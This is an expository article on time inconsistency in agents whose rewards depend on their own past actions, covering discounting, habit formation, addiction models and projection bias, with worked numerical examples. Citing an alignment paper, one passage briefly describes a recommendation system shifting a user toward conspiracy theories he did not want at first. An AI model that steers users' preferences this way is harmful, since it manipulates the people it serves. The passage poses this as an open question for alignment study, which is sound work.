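# Time-inconsistent preferences in agents whose reward depends on their own past actions

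## Rewards, plans and the meaning of time inconsistency

Time inconsistency occurs when an agent makes a plan but later prefers a different choice, even though it has learned nothing that explains the change. An agent is anything that chooses repeatedly and ranks the results, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists have studied time inconsistency since the 1950s, mostly as a matter of impatience. For example, people plan to start saving next month, then put it off again when the month arrives.

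A less familiar form of time inconsistency may arise in agents whose rewards depend on their own past actions. Smoking one cigarette makes a smoker want the next one more, while eating a favourite dish three nights in a row makes it less appealing. Such an agent changes its ranking of the options by acting on it, so it may later abandon a plan it prefers today.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions (what the agent can do in each state), a rule, sometimes random, that gives the next state, and a reward function that assigns a number, called the stage reward, to each step.

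*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines how far one can infer what people want from what they do, and includes a small example about a gym. The agent starts outside and can either go home, for a stage reward of 0, or buy a membership, for −1. As a member, it can go home, for 0, or exercise, for −16. If it exercises, it receives the benefits at the next step, for +30, and the process ends.

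A policy is a rule that names an action for every situation the agent might reach. "Buy, then exercise" is one policy for the gym. To compare policies, the agent calculates the discounted return of each, which is the sum of its stage rewards, normally with less weight on later ones. Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away has weight δ^t, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Buying and then exercising has a return of −1 − 16δ + 30δ². This is 8.9 at δ = 0.9, so the agent should join, but −1.5 at δ = 0.5, so the agent should stay out.

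The word "Markov" refers to the assumption here that the stage reward depends only on the present state and action. Exercise reduces the member's reward by 16 whether this is the first session or the hundredth.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers a more general agent, whose reward may depend on its whole history of actions and states. In one example, a diner chooses pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. Suppose pizza is worth 3, pasta is worth 2, and repeating a dish subtracts 2. Then pizza is worth 3 and pasta 0 after a pasta night, but pizza is worth 1 and pasta 2 after a pizza night. The ranking of the same two dishes therefore depends on what the diner ate the night before. This reward is history-dependent, and the drop in an action's reward when it is repeated is called satiation.

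When a habit forms, past consumption raises the value of consuming again. Gordon and Sun (2015), in *A Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction*, a study of cigarette taxes, treat addiction as a link between a consumer's past and present decisions. For example, the same cigarette at the same price is worth more to someone who smoked all last year than to someone who has never smoked.

Whether the Markov assumption holds depends on how one defines the state. If the state includes last night's dinner, the diner's reward again depends only on the present state and action, so the assumption formally holds, even though the diner's tastes still change with what it eats.

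### Abandoning the best plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who picks the best way to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and who remains free to reconsider. Strotz concluded that this person generally will not keep to the plan, even if his expectations about his future desires and means prove correct. In this sense, an agent is time-inconsistent if, with no new information, it ranks the continuations of a plan differently when it reaches them than it did beforehand.

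In the standard example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, as Lattimore and Hutter note. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $110 tomorrow and $100 today, they take the $100. The only difference is that both dates are now 30 days closer.

An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference in this way. At the start, the two options are worth 110δ³¹ and 100δ³⁰, and on day 30 they are worth 110δ and 100. The ratio is 1.1δ both times, because each extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion whenever that day falls. The agent prefers the larger sum on both dates if δ is above 10/11, and the smaller sum on both dates if δ is below it.

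Hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists think fits people better, lacks that property. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a version for the money case in which a reward d days away has weight 1/(1 + d). Moving a reward from day 30 to day 31 lowers its value by about 3 per cent, and an extra ten dollars more than makes up for that. Moving it from today to tomorrow halves its value, and the extra ten dollars is no longer enough, so the preference reverses. Halving the value of money overnight is an extreme rate, but with weights of 1/(1 + κd), any κ above 0.1 produces the same reversal.

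A simpler formula isolates the pull of the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, take it from earlier work by Phelps and Pollak. Writing r for the stage reward, the value of a stream of rewards as seen at time t is

U_t = r_t + β(δr_{t+1} + δ²r_{t+2} + δ³r_{t+3} + …)

Here δ represents ordinary long-run discounting, and β, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, scales down everything in the future. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. A β below 1 gives the agent present bias, which gets stronger as β gets smaller. The agent judges two future dates patiently because β cancels out between them, but once the nearer date arrives, β applies only to the later one. The three kinds of weighting treat the money case as follows.

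| Weighting | 30 days ahead: $100 against $110 | On day 30: $100 against $110 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 21.5 against 22.4 | 100 against 104.5 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + d) | 3.2 against 3.4 | 100 against 55 |
| β–δ, with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 | 80 against 88 | 100 against 88 |

The same pattern applies to unpleasant tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They say that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. They present this as a familiar observation rather than a measured result, but they cite psychological research for the general pattern.

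Strotz proved that exponential weights are the only ones that guarantee consistency, as long as the weight on a reward depends on its distance from the present. Exponential weights imply a constant discount rate, so the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. A person dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 therefore makes the same choice in 1956 as in 1957.

The proviso about distance matters because weights tied to the calendar date itself never cause a change of plan. Strotz might value a glass of champagne on 26 September highly because the date is near, or because it is his birthday. If the reason is his birthday, it applies equally when he plans in March. Lattimore and Hutter generalized this point to agents whose weights may change with age. They proved that such an agent is consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at each age are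 its original weights for the remaining dates, multiplied by some constant. An agent that cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and not at all about later days, meets this condition even though its discounting is not exponential.

An agent that always looks just two steps ahead is time-inconsistent, and it can do very badly as a result. Lattimore and Hutter put such an agent in an environment where it can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows slowly the longer it waits. At each step, collecting at the next one looks better than collecting now, so the agent waits, faces the same choice again, and never collects anything. An exponential discounter in the same environment waits a while and then collects. Lattimore and Hutter designed this as a worst case. They think such serious trouble is rare in game-playing programs, which often search to a fixed depth, because few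 games have rewards structured this way.

### Naive, sophisticated, precommitted and resolute agents

Outside the gym, a hyperbolic discounter with weights of 1/(1 + t) values joining and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and going straight home at 0, so its best plan is to join and exercise. Once it is inside and has paid the fee, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home at 0. There is no single answer to what the agent should do about this reversal, and the literature distinguishes several kinds of agent by how they respond. The agent at each date is customarily described as a separate "self", with its own preferences and control over only its own step.

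A naive agent plans as if its later selves will follow today's plan. It is the only one of these agents that buys the membership and then goes home without exercising.

A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will choose and plans around it. Foreseeing that it would not exercise, it never joins.

A precommitted agent can bind its later selves to today's plan. When it joins, it might promise a friend a forfeit large enough to make skipping the session the worse choice. Or it might remove the choice altogether, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

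A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan because it adopted that plan, even though nothing binds it to do so. It joins and exercises, although when the time comes, it would rank going home above exercising.

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all the same as the optimal policy. These policies can differ only when the agent's preferences at different times conflict.

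People seem to be partly sophisticated and partly naive about their future behavior. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock money away until December, as evidence of sophistication, since a naive person would see no reason to restrict tomorrow's choices. But they also note that people keep expecting to have willpower tomorrow that they lacked today. Strotz thought the main question was why people don't precommit more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, because someone unsure of his future tastes and opportunities will also value keeping his options open.

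Resoluteness is the disputed one. Strotz held that it is not rational to obey a plan merely because it was once the best. Several philosophers disagree, among them Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out. On their account, adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later even if it changes none of the payoffs. The disagreement comes down to what one assesses for rationality, the single choice in front of the agent or the way of deliberating that produced it. (Bratman has since moved some way back, and suggests that in such cases there may be rational pressure on the agent to change its present preference.)

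### News, noise and mistakes

An agent can abandon a plan without being time-inconsistent, most commonly because it learns something new. If it plans to exercise but finds the gym shut and goes home, it is still consistent, because a complete policy already covers that possibility. It is inconsistent if it reaches a situation the plan provided for and prefers to do something else. Lattimore and Hutter therefore define consistency as the requirement that the policy that is best by the agent's earlier weights and the policy that is best by its later ones give the same action at every history the agent could reach.

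Random choice is also different from time inconsistency. Evans and colleagues model agents that usually take the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, with a parameter that sets how often. A noisy agent may walk into a donut shop by accident, without changing how it ranks donuts and vegetables. A naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for the vegetarian café but comes to prefer the donut when it passes the donut shop on the way. A sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

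Telling these apart from behaviour is hard. In one test by Evans and colleagues, an agent ate at the donut shop on two occasions out of three, and the model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because the pattern of lapses was consistent with temptation. That is not much better than even odds, though the probability rose when they assumed that slips were rarer. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. False beliefs are another possible explanation, since the long detour round the donut shop also fits an agent that was heading for a noodle bar and did not know it had closed.

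Finally, a plain error goes away once someone points it out. An agent that added up the gym rewards wrongly will change its plan when it sees the correct sum. The hyperbolic discounter has no such error to correct, because it did both of its sums correctly even though the results conflict.

### When the agent's own acts change its preferences

In the money case, the agent's preference reverses because day 30 gets closer, which happens whatever the agent does. With a history-dependent reward, the agent's own past actions change its preferences. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote an economist's summary: "Choice depends on tastes and tastes depend on past choices." The diner prefers pasta on Tuesday because it ate pizza on Monday, and if it had eaten pasta on Monday, it would prefer pizza on Tuesday. This change over time in how an agent ranks the same options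 is called preference drift.

Drift alone does not make an agent abandon its plan. On Monday the diner can foresee that it will want pasta on Tuesday, and plan for pasta. Strotz allowed for this, and his theorem holds however the reward at each date depends on past consumption, as long as the rule that produces the reward does not depend on the date from which the agent evaluates its plan.

Suppose someone who has never smoked plans to have one cigarette on Monday and none after that. They discount exponentially, have no present bias, and know exactly what the first cigarette will do. By Tuesday, it has made a second one attractive. They may now want to drop the plan, even though the reasoning from the money case suggests they should keep to it. Whether that can happen depends on which tastes they used on Monday to value Tuesday, either the ones they had then or the ones they knew they were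 about to acquire.

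## When a reward that depends on past actions causes inconsistency

Consider a smoker for whom a cigarette on Monday increases the desire for a second one on Tuesday. If they plan on Monday using the tastes they will have on Tuesday, they keep to the plan because it already accounts for the stronger desire. They plan to stop at one cigarette only if stopping will still be the better choice on Tuesday. If they plan using Monday's tastes instead, they can sincerely intend to stop and then smoke the second cigarette anyway. The reward depends on past actions in the same way in both cases, so the reward alone cannot explain the inconsistency.

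### Why the ranking survives the first step

Suppose an agent has the history h and is about to take an action a. It is comparing two plans, π and ρ, for everything that comes afterwards. Write aπ for "take a, then follow π", ha for the history once the agent has taken a, and r(h, a) for the stage reward, which may depend on the whole of h. The value of a plan is the first reward plus δ times the value of the rest:

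V(h, aπ) = r(h, a) + δV(ha, π)

The same formula holds for ρ. Subtracting one from the other gives

V(h, aπ) − V(h, aρ) = δ[V(ha, π) − V(ha, ρ)]

The first reward cancels because both plans begin with the same action a. This leaves the difference between the plans that the agent will see after taking a, multiplied by a positive number. If the agent prefers π to ρ before taking a, it therefore still prefers π afterwards, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument holds however r depends on h. The reward could rise or fall with repetition, or depend on a single action taken years earlier.

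The diner values pizza at 3 and pasta at 2, minus 2 for repeating the previous night's dish. It ate pasta on Sunday and plans to eat pizza on Monday. With δ = 0.9, pizza on both nights is worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 on Monday, and pizza followed by pasta is worth 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. On Tuesday, pasta is still ahead, by 2 to 1. The diner preferred pizza for dinner on Monday and prefers pasta on Tuesday, but its ranking of Tuesday's dinners, given pizza on Monday, has not changed.

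Lattimore and Hutter's theorem on discount weights supports the same conclusion, because it also covers environments where rewards depend on the whole history. A diner who tires of pizza therefore needs no special discount weights to be consistent.

Decision theorists state the property as an axiom, called dynamic consistency. With ≻ and a history as its subscript meaning "is preferred after that history", it reads

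aπ ≻_h aρ if and only if π ≻_{ha} ρ

In words, the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses this two-way form for preferences that depend on the present state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a version for preferences that depend on the whole history, where the agent may not know which state comes next. If the agent will find one continuation at least as good as another whichever state follows, the axiom requires it to find that continuation at least as good beforehand. Haskell uses this axiom and some further conditions to derive a recursive formula for the value of a plan.

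Haskell's agent may rank the same plans differently after a traumatic history than after a happy one. This does not violate the axiom, which compares how the agent ranks the same continuations of a single history just before it reaches the end of that history and once it gets there.

Pitis also gives a partial converse. If preferences satisfy dynamic consistency and the standard axioms of expected utility, then some function of the form "reward plus weight times the value of the rest" represents them, where the weight may vary with the state and the action. So a cigarette could make a smoker care less about everything that follows without making the smoker inconsistent, as long as the calculation on Monday already uses the reduced weight.

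The argument for consistency relies on four premises:

- The agent judges each future step by the reward that will apply at that step.
- It correctly foresees how its actions will change that reward.
- It weights future dates exponentially, or counts them equally up to a fixed end date.
- It adds the weighted rewards up.

Each of them can fail while the other three hold.

### Judging the future by present tastes

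Let θ stand for an agent's tastes, so that R_θ is the reward function of an agent with those tastes, and θ_t describes the agent at step t. An agent making a plan at step k can value the future in two ways:

Real-time-reward evaluation: the sum over t ≥ k of δ^(t−k) R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t)

Current-reward evaluation: the sum over t ≥ k of δ^(t−k) R_{θ_k}(s_t, a_t)

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on θ. The agent judges each step by the tastes it will have at that step in the upper formula, and by the tastes it has now in the lower one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which is about AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call the upper formula the real-time reward objective. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call the lower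 one "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function.

Under current-reward evaluation, the agent may know exactly how its tastes will change and still judge the future by its present tastes. But once it acts, θ_k becomes θ_{k+1}, and it judges the remaining steps by a different reward function. The subtraction that proved consistency no longer works, because the value of the remaining steps before the first step and their value afterwards are different quantities. The agent's objective depends on the date and state from which it evaluates its plan, which *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of the mathematics of time inconsistency, lists among the general sources of inconsistency.

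The economist Peter Hammond described the simple case of a "potential addict" in 1976. The agent can abstain from a drug or try it. If it tries the drug, its tastes change, and it then chooses whether to quit or continue. The numbers below are illustrative, and there is no discounting.

| Plan | First step | Second step, by initial tastes | Second step, by changed tastes | Total by initial tastes | Total by real-time rewards |
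|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Try, then quit | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Try, then continue | 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

With current-reward evaluation, the agent at first prefers to try the drug and then quit, a plan it values at 2. Once it has tried the drug, it values continuing at 1 and quitting at −2, so it prefers to continue.

The outcome depends on the kind of agent. The naive agent tries the drug, intending to quit, but then continues. Its initial tastes value this at −1, the worst of the three results. The sophisticated agent foresees that trying the drug will lead to continuing, so it compares −1 with 0 and abstains. The precommitted agent first makes it impossible to continue, then tries the drug, quits and gets 2. The resolute agent does the same without precommitting, even though it would rank continuing higher at the second step.

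With real-time-reward evaluation, these agents face no conflict. Trying and continuing is worth 2 + 1 = 3, and the other two plans are each worth 0, so the agent plans to become an addict and becomes one. It is consistent, but consistency only guarantees that its plans and actions match. By the tastes it had at the start, it has chosen the worst of the three plans.

The naive agent and the real-time-reward agent also behave identically. Both try the drug and keep taking it, so an observer who saw only their actions could not tell which one had meant to quit.

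Under current-reward evaluation, a change in tastes causes a reversal only if it is large enough to change how the agent ranks its remaining options. If the drug made continuing worth −1 instead of −3, and left quitting at 0, the agent would find continuing more tempting but would still quit.

The reversal also depends on the agent changing the standard it judges by. If the potential addict kept using its initial tastes after trying the drug, it would value continuing at −3 both before and after, and would quit as planned. Carroll and colleagues call judging by initial tastes the initial reward objective, and it is as consistent as real-time-reward evaluation. Inconsistency arises when the agent, at each step, judges its whole future by its latest tastes.

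### Misjudging how tastes will change

An agent may intend to judge each future step by the tastes it will have then, but predict those tastes badly. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but systematically underestimate how much. For example, a student under stress starts smoking, planning to quit at graduation, but underestimates how strong the addiction will be and is still smoking years later.

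Their formula puts the prediction somewhere between the truth and the present. If an agent's tastes are now θ′ and will later be θ, the reward it predicts for an action a is

(1 − α)R_θ(a) + αR_θ′(a)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent predicts its tastes correctly, and at 1 it expects them to stay as they are.

Before trying the drug, the potential addict predicts that continuing will be worth 1 − 4α and quitting −2 + 2α, which are equal at α = 0.5. With a weaker bias, say α = 0.3, the agent expects to prefer continuing, so it plans to continue and does, even though it has misjudged the size of the craving. With a stronger bias, say α = 0.8, it expects continuing to be worth −2.2 and quitting −0.4. It therefore tries the drug intending to quit, but then finds that continuing is worth 1 and quitting −2. An inaccurate prediction makes the agent inconsistent only if it gets the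 order of the options wrong.

Among the evidence that Loewenstein and colleagues cite for the bias is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some workers chose when they were hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack would arrive either at a hungry time of day or after lunch. Among those who were hungry on both occasions, 78 per cent chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full on both. The figure was 56 per cent for workers who were full but expected to be hungry, and 42 per cent for those who were hungry but expected to be full. If the matched groups show what people really want in each condition, the other two groups adjusted for their future hunger in the right direction, but not by enough.

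Hunger, though, rises and falls every day, and people have had a lifetime to learn about it. Slower changes are closer to habit. In one comparison, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The gap is consistent with people underestimating how well they would adapt, but the two groups may also have used the scale differently. Loewenstein and colleagues cite later work against that second explanation, in which a more precise scale widened the gap. The one exception they know of to the general pattern is noise, which people expect to get used to but which tends to irritate them more over time.

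The bias also affects saving. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, a person spreads a fixed income over several periods. Their enjoyment in each period depends on how far their spending exceeds a habit stock, here a running average of past spending. Someone who underestimates how quickly the habit will grow plans to spend too much early in life. As the habit grows, they may also spend more than they planned.

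Loewenstein and colleagues work out when this happens in a three-period version. A growing habit makes spending more attractive in both remaining periods, so the person changes the plan only if the increase is larger in one of them. That depends on how the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. If it falls steeply at first and then more gently, as in most of the functions economists use, a person with a partial bias spends more in the second period than planned. If it falls in a straight line, the person sticks to the plan, even if it was a bad one. A person with a complete bias (α = 1) also sticks to the plan. They expect no change in tastes, so they plan to spend the same amount in every period, and after their tastes do change, they still have no reason to treat the last two periods differently.

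At α = 1, an agent with projection bias makes the same calculation as a naive agent with current-reward evaluation, but for a different reason. Suppose both agents get an accurate description of the craving before they try the drug, and both believe it. The agent with projection bias learns that it will value continuing at 1 and changes its plan. The agent with current-reward evaluation already knew this and still wants to quit. Better information does not remove its problem, which is a conflict between two standards.

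In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, a person's true preferences are time-consistent, and only their perceived preferences may be inconsistent. That makes projection bias closer to a plain error than present bias is. People can partly correct it. Healthy people's predictions moved closer to what patients report when researchers induced them to think harder about adaptation. People can also know about the bias in general and still fall for it each time, which is why some shoppers make a rule of never buying food on an empty stomach.

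### Weights that shift as time passes

Suppose the agent uses real-time-reward evaluation and predicts its tastes perfectly, but does not discount exponentially. To show what this changes, we add a third step to the potential addict example. Say quitting gives −2 on the second step and 0 on the third, while continuing gives 1 on the second and −4 on the third, when the agent's health suffers. Each number is the reward according to the agent's tastes at that step.

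Without discounting, quitting is worth −2 and continuing is worth 1 − 4 = −3, viewed from either the first or second step, so the agent plans to quit and does. Suppose instead that the agent has present bias, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. At the first step, both options lie in the future, so quitting is worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 and continuing is worth 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8. The agent still plans to quit. But at the second step, quitting is worth −2 and continuing is worth 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4, so it continues.

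A rolling horizon can produce the opposite reversal with the same numbers. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one ignores the third step when it plans. It expects continuing to be worth 1 and quitting −2, so it plans to continue. One step later, its horizon includes the health cost, the value of continuing falls to −3, and the agent quits. Its earlier plan was the worse one, so abandoning a plan is not always a mistake. An agent with a fixed end date would have counted the same steps both times and kept to its plan, whatever that date was.

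In both cases the agent's actions determine which rewards it faces, but the shift in weights causes the reversal. The reversal would still occur if the same rewards came from a schedule that no one's actions could change.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on how much an agent loses, judged by its original weights, when it keeps replanning with new ones. The loss is small if the weights on each date change little in total from one step to the next. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights, for example, cannot cause anything like the endless waiting of the agent that looks two steps ahead.

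Inconsistent weights can also come from combining consistent ones. In an example that Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares about play mostly when it is immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each objective taken alone would give a perfectly consistent agent. Adding their values together gives the following totals:

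| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day the agent faces the same four options with the same values, so it plays for one more day. It makes the same choice every day and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

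This problem extends beyond the numbers in one example. Pitis proves that if the discount factors of several objectives can differ, no general method of combining the objectives is dynamically consistent and also meets three other conditions: the combined preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, they rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and every objective has some influence on them. This matters for agents with history-dependent rewards because they may well have more than one objective. Someone who discounts the pleasure of a cigarette faster than damage to their health has the same problem as the procrastinator, even if they never form a habit.

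### Objectives that are not sums

Some agents care about something other than a total, such as investors, who often want a high average return with little spread around it. Such a goal leads to inconsistency because its objective applies a nonlinear function, such as the square in a variance, to an average (He and Zhou).

Suppose an agent scores its prospects as the mean payoff minus 0.2 times the variance. If a coin lands tails, the agent gets nothing, and if it lands heads, the agent may take either $10 or $6. Before the toss, planning to take the $10 gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, for a score of 0. Planning to take the $6 gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, for a score of 1.2. So the agent plans to take the $6, because the lower variance more than makes up for the lower mean. Then the coin lands heads. Neither option has any variance now, so the agent takes the $10. It changes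 its choice even though the plan was already about what to do after heads, so the toss gave it no reason to reconsider.

A goal that concerns a whole history need not cause inconsistency. Suppose a diner cares only about the best meal of the week, and Monday's dinner was worth 5. On Tuesday the diner can go to a reliable restaurant, where the meal is worth 4, or try a new one, where it is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The reliable restaurant would leave the week's best meal at 5, while the new one would raise it to 5.5 on average, so on Monday the diner plans to try the new one. If on Tuesday the diner considers only the meals still to come, they compare 4 with an average of 3 and go to the reliable restaurant instead.

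The diner changes its plan because it leaves Monday out of account, and a history-dependent reward can put Monday back in. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general recipe. If u(h) is a fixed utility for each history, define the stage reward as the change in utility that an action brings:

r(h, a) = u(ha) − u(h)

Without discounting, these rewards sum to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, because the terms in between cancel. For the diner, the reliable restaurant now has a reward of 0, since it cannot improve on Monday's meal, and the new one has an average reward of 0.5. The diner reaches the same answer on both days.

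In this case, dependence on past actions keeps the agent consistent. The same solution does not work for the investor's goal, because the spread between heads and tails depends on both histories, so no fixed utility function over individual histories can express it.

### Whether a new taste is only a new state

One might object that an agent's tastes never need to change. The state can include its habits, just as it can include last night's dinner. Smoking then moves the agent to a state where cigarettes are worth more, as walking into the rain moves it to one where an umbrella is worth more. One fixed reward function covers every state, and an exponential discounter with a fixed reward function is consistent. On this view, the potential addict who tries the drug and continues has moved from one state to another and chosen well in both.

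Carroll and colleagues mention a person who has just eaten breakfast and does not want an assistant to serve another, and they doubt that this should count as a change in the person's reward function. Their doubt is quite persuasive for satiation, since it would be odd to judge a second breakfast at ten by how hungry the person was early that morning.

They do not think that adding tastes to the state settles the matter in general, because someone still has to decide what reward to assign to each combination. The obvious choice is to set the reward by the tastes the agent has in that state. But this is the same as real-time-reward evaluation, so it assumes the answer. If it is not meant as a choice of how to evaluate reward, the enlarged state leaves the question open.

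In the example of the potential addict, the state can record whether the agent has tried the drug. Suppose that in one model, once the agent has tried it, the reward is 1 for continuing and −2 for quitting. The best policy is then to try the drug and continue. In another model, the rewards are −3 for continuing and 0 for quitting, and the best policy is to try the drug and quit. Both models are ordinary Markov decision processes, and an agent that maximizes reward in either one is consistent. The definition of a state doesn't determine which set of rewards to use.

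Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed rule that scores a complete history, whether by initial tastes, final tastes or the tastes of each moment, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. Its state contains the whole history, and its reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score. Since every fixed rule can be rewritten this way, the fact that real-time-reward evaluation can be is no argument for it. The result does not cover current-reward evaluation, because the agent switches to a new rule whenever its tastes change, in effect solving a different decision process each time.

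Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever use the mathematics to decide whose evaluation should count. In one of their examples, a recommendation system can show a man conspiracy theories, which he does not want at first but will want once he has seen them. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman to exercise, which she does not want while tired but will want once she has energy. The two cases have identical states, actions and rewards, yet many people would respect the man's initial preferences and the woman's later ones. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model leaving out whatever distinguishes the cases, but they reply that in practice nobody knows how to fill all such gaps.

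The objection is therefore right about consistency, but its conclusion doesn't follow. An agent that judges each step by its tastes at that step has no conflict to resolve, however much its tastes change. Whether a particular agent does this is partly an empirical question, and one piece of evidence is whether it tries to restrict its own later choices. The potential addict with real-time-reward evaluation would never give up any reward for a device that forces it to quit, because the device would reduce its total reward from 3 to 0. A sophisticated potential addict with current-reward evaluation would give up as much as 2 for the device, since it could then try the drug safely instead of abstaining.

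Real addicts do seek out such devices. In *Dangers of Willpower*, Ainslie gives the example of disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. He points out that conventional utility theory can explain why a naive person starts taking a drug and why a contented user carries on, but a consistent maximizer would have no reason to buy disulfiram. So at least one of the four premises probably fails for people who buy it, though we can't tell which from the purchase alone. The three-step addict with present bias judges each step by the tastes it has at that step, and if it could foresee its own lapse, it too would pay to be made to quit.

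## Habit formation: rewards that change in favour of what was done before

The potential addict had one set of tastes before trying the drug and another afterwards. Most habits build up and fade more gradually, so modelling them requires a running count of the agent's past actions. With that count, one can work out when an agent will keep a habit, when it will quit, and when it will keep planning to quit without ever doing so.

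### The habit stock

Economists keep this count with a habit stock, a number that rises when the agent chooses an action and shrinks as time passes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, a study of smartphone use, update it with the rule

S_{t+1} = q(S_t + x_t)

Here x_t is the amount the agent consumes at step t, and q is the persistence of memory, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose q = 0.8 and someone takes up smoking at ten cigarettes a day. The stock is 8 after the first day and 14.4 after the second, and it levels off at 40, where each day's cigarettes replace what the stock loses. If the smoker quits, the stock falls by a fifth each day. When the stock is included in the state, the reward again depends only on the present state and action, so there is no need to record every cigarette. A summary of past actions that does this is called a memory state.

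When an agent chooses between actions, we can conveniently rescale the stock to each action's share of past choices, with recent choices counting most. If q = 0.8, an action's share s becomes 0.8s + 0.2 when the agent chooses that action and 0.8s otherwise.

Suppose action A has a base value of 1, action B has a base value of 1.2, and the reward for each is its base value plus its share. An agent that has settled on A earns 1 + 1 = 2 a step. If it switches to B for good, it earns only 1.2 at first, because it has no habit of B. It then earns 1.4, then 1.56, and in general 2.2 − 0.8^n at step n, counting from 0. From step 8 on, it earns more at every step than it would have by staying with A.

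*A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) compares habit formation with the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like something more simply because they have encountered it more often. In some experiments, this liking peaks and then declines.

### Tolerance and reinforcement

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) distinguishes two effects that studies of harmful addictions usually find. Tolerance means that a given amount is less satisfying to someone who has consumed more in the past. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later.

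A single formula can capture both effects of a habit, which makes the smoker less satisfied and the next cigarette more valuable. Let the reward from smoking x cigarettes be √(x − kS), where kS is the number the smoker is used to. Someone with no habit gets a reward of 3.16 from ten cigarettes, and an eleventh would add 0.15. Someone used to six gets only 2 from ten cigarettes, but an eleventh would add 0.24.

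Reinforcement and tolerance can also occur separately. The example with A and B has reinforcement without tolerance, because past choices only add to the reward. A smoker's cough might produce tolerance alone, if it makes every day worse by the same amount however much the person smokes that day. It would then lower satisfaction without making another cigarette more attractive.

In someone who looks ahead, a stronger craving doesn't guarantee reinforcement. As the stock grows, another cigarette becomes more tempting today, but it may also do more damage later. For rewards that are quadratic in consumption and in the stock, Becker and Murphy show that past consumption raises present consumption exactly when

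(i + 2d)M > H

In this condition, which economists call adjacent complementarity, i is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and d is the rate at which the stock wears off. M is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the value of further consumption, and H is the rate at which the harm from each extra unit grows as the stock rises. With i = 0.05 and d = 0.2, M must exceed about 2.2 times H. If i rises to 0.5, M must exceed only about 1.1 times H. Impatient people are therefore more prone to habits, and for someone who ignores the future altogether, the condition holds whenever M is positive.

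### Habits without foresight

Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970) is an early treatment of habits in the theory of consumer demand. Becker and Murphy classify its consumer as myopic. The consumer's tastes depend on past consumption, but each day the consumer takes them as given and buys whatever is best for that day, ignoring how the purchases will affect tomorrow's tastes.

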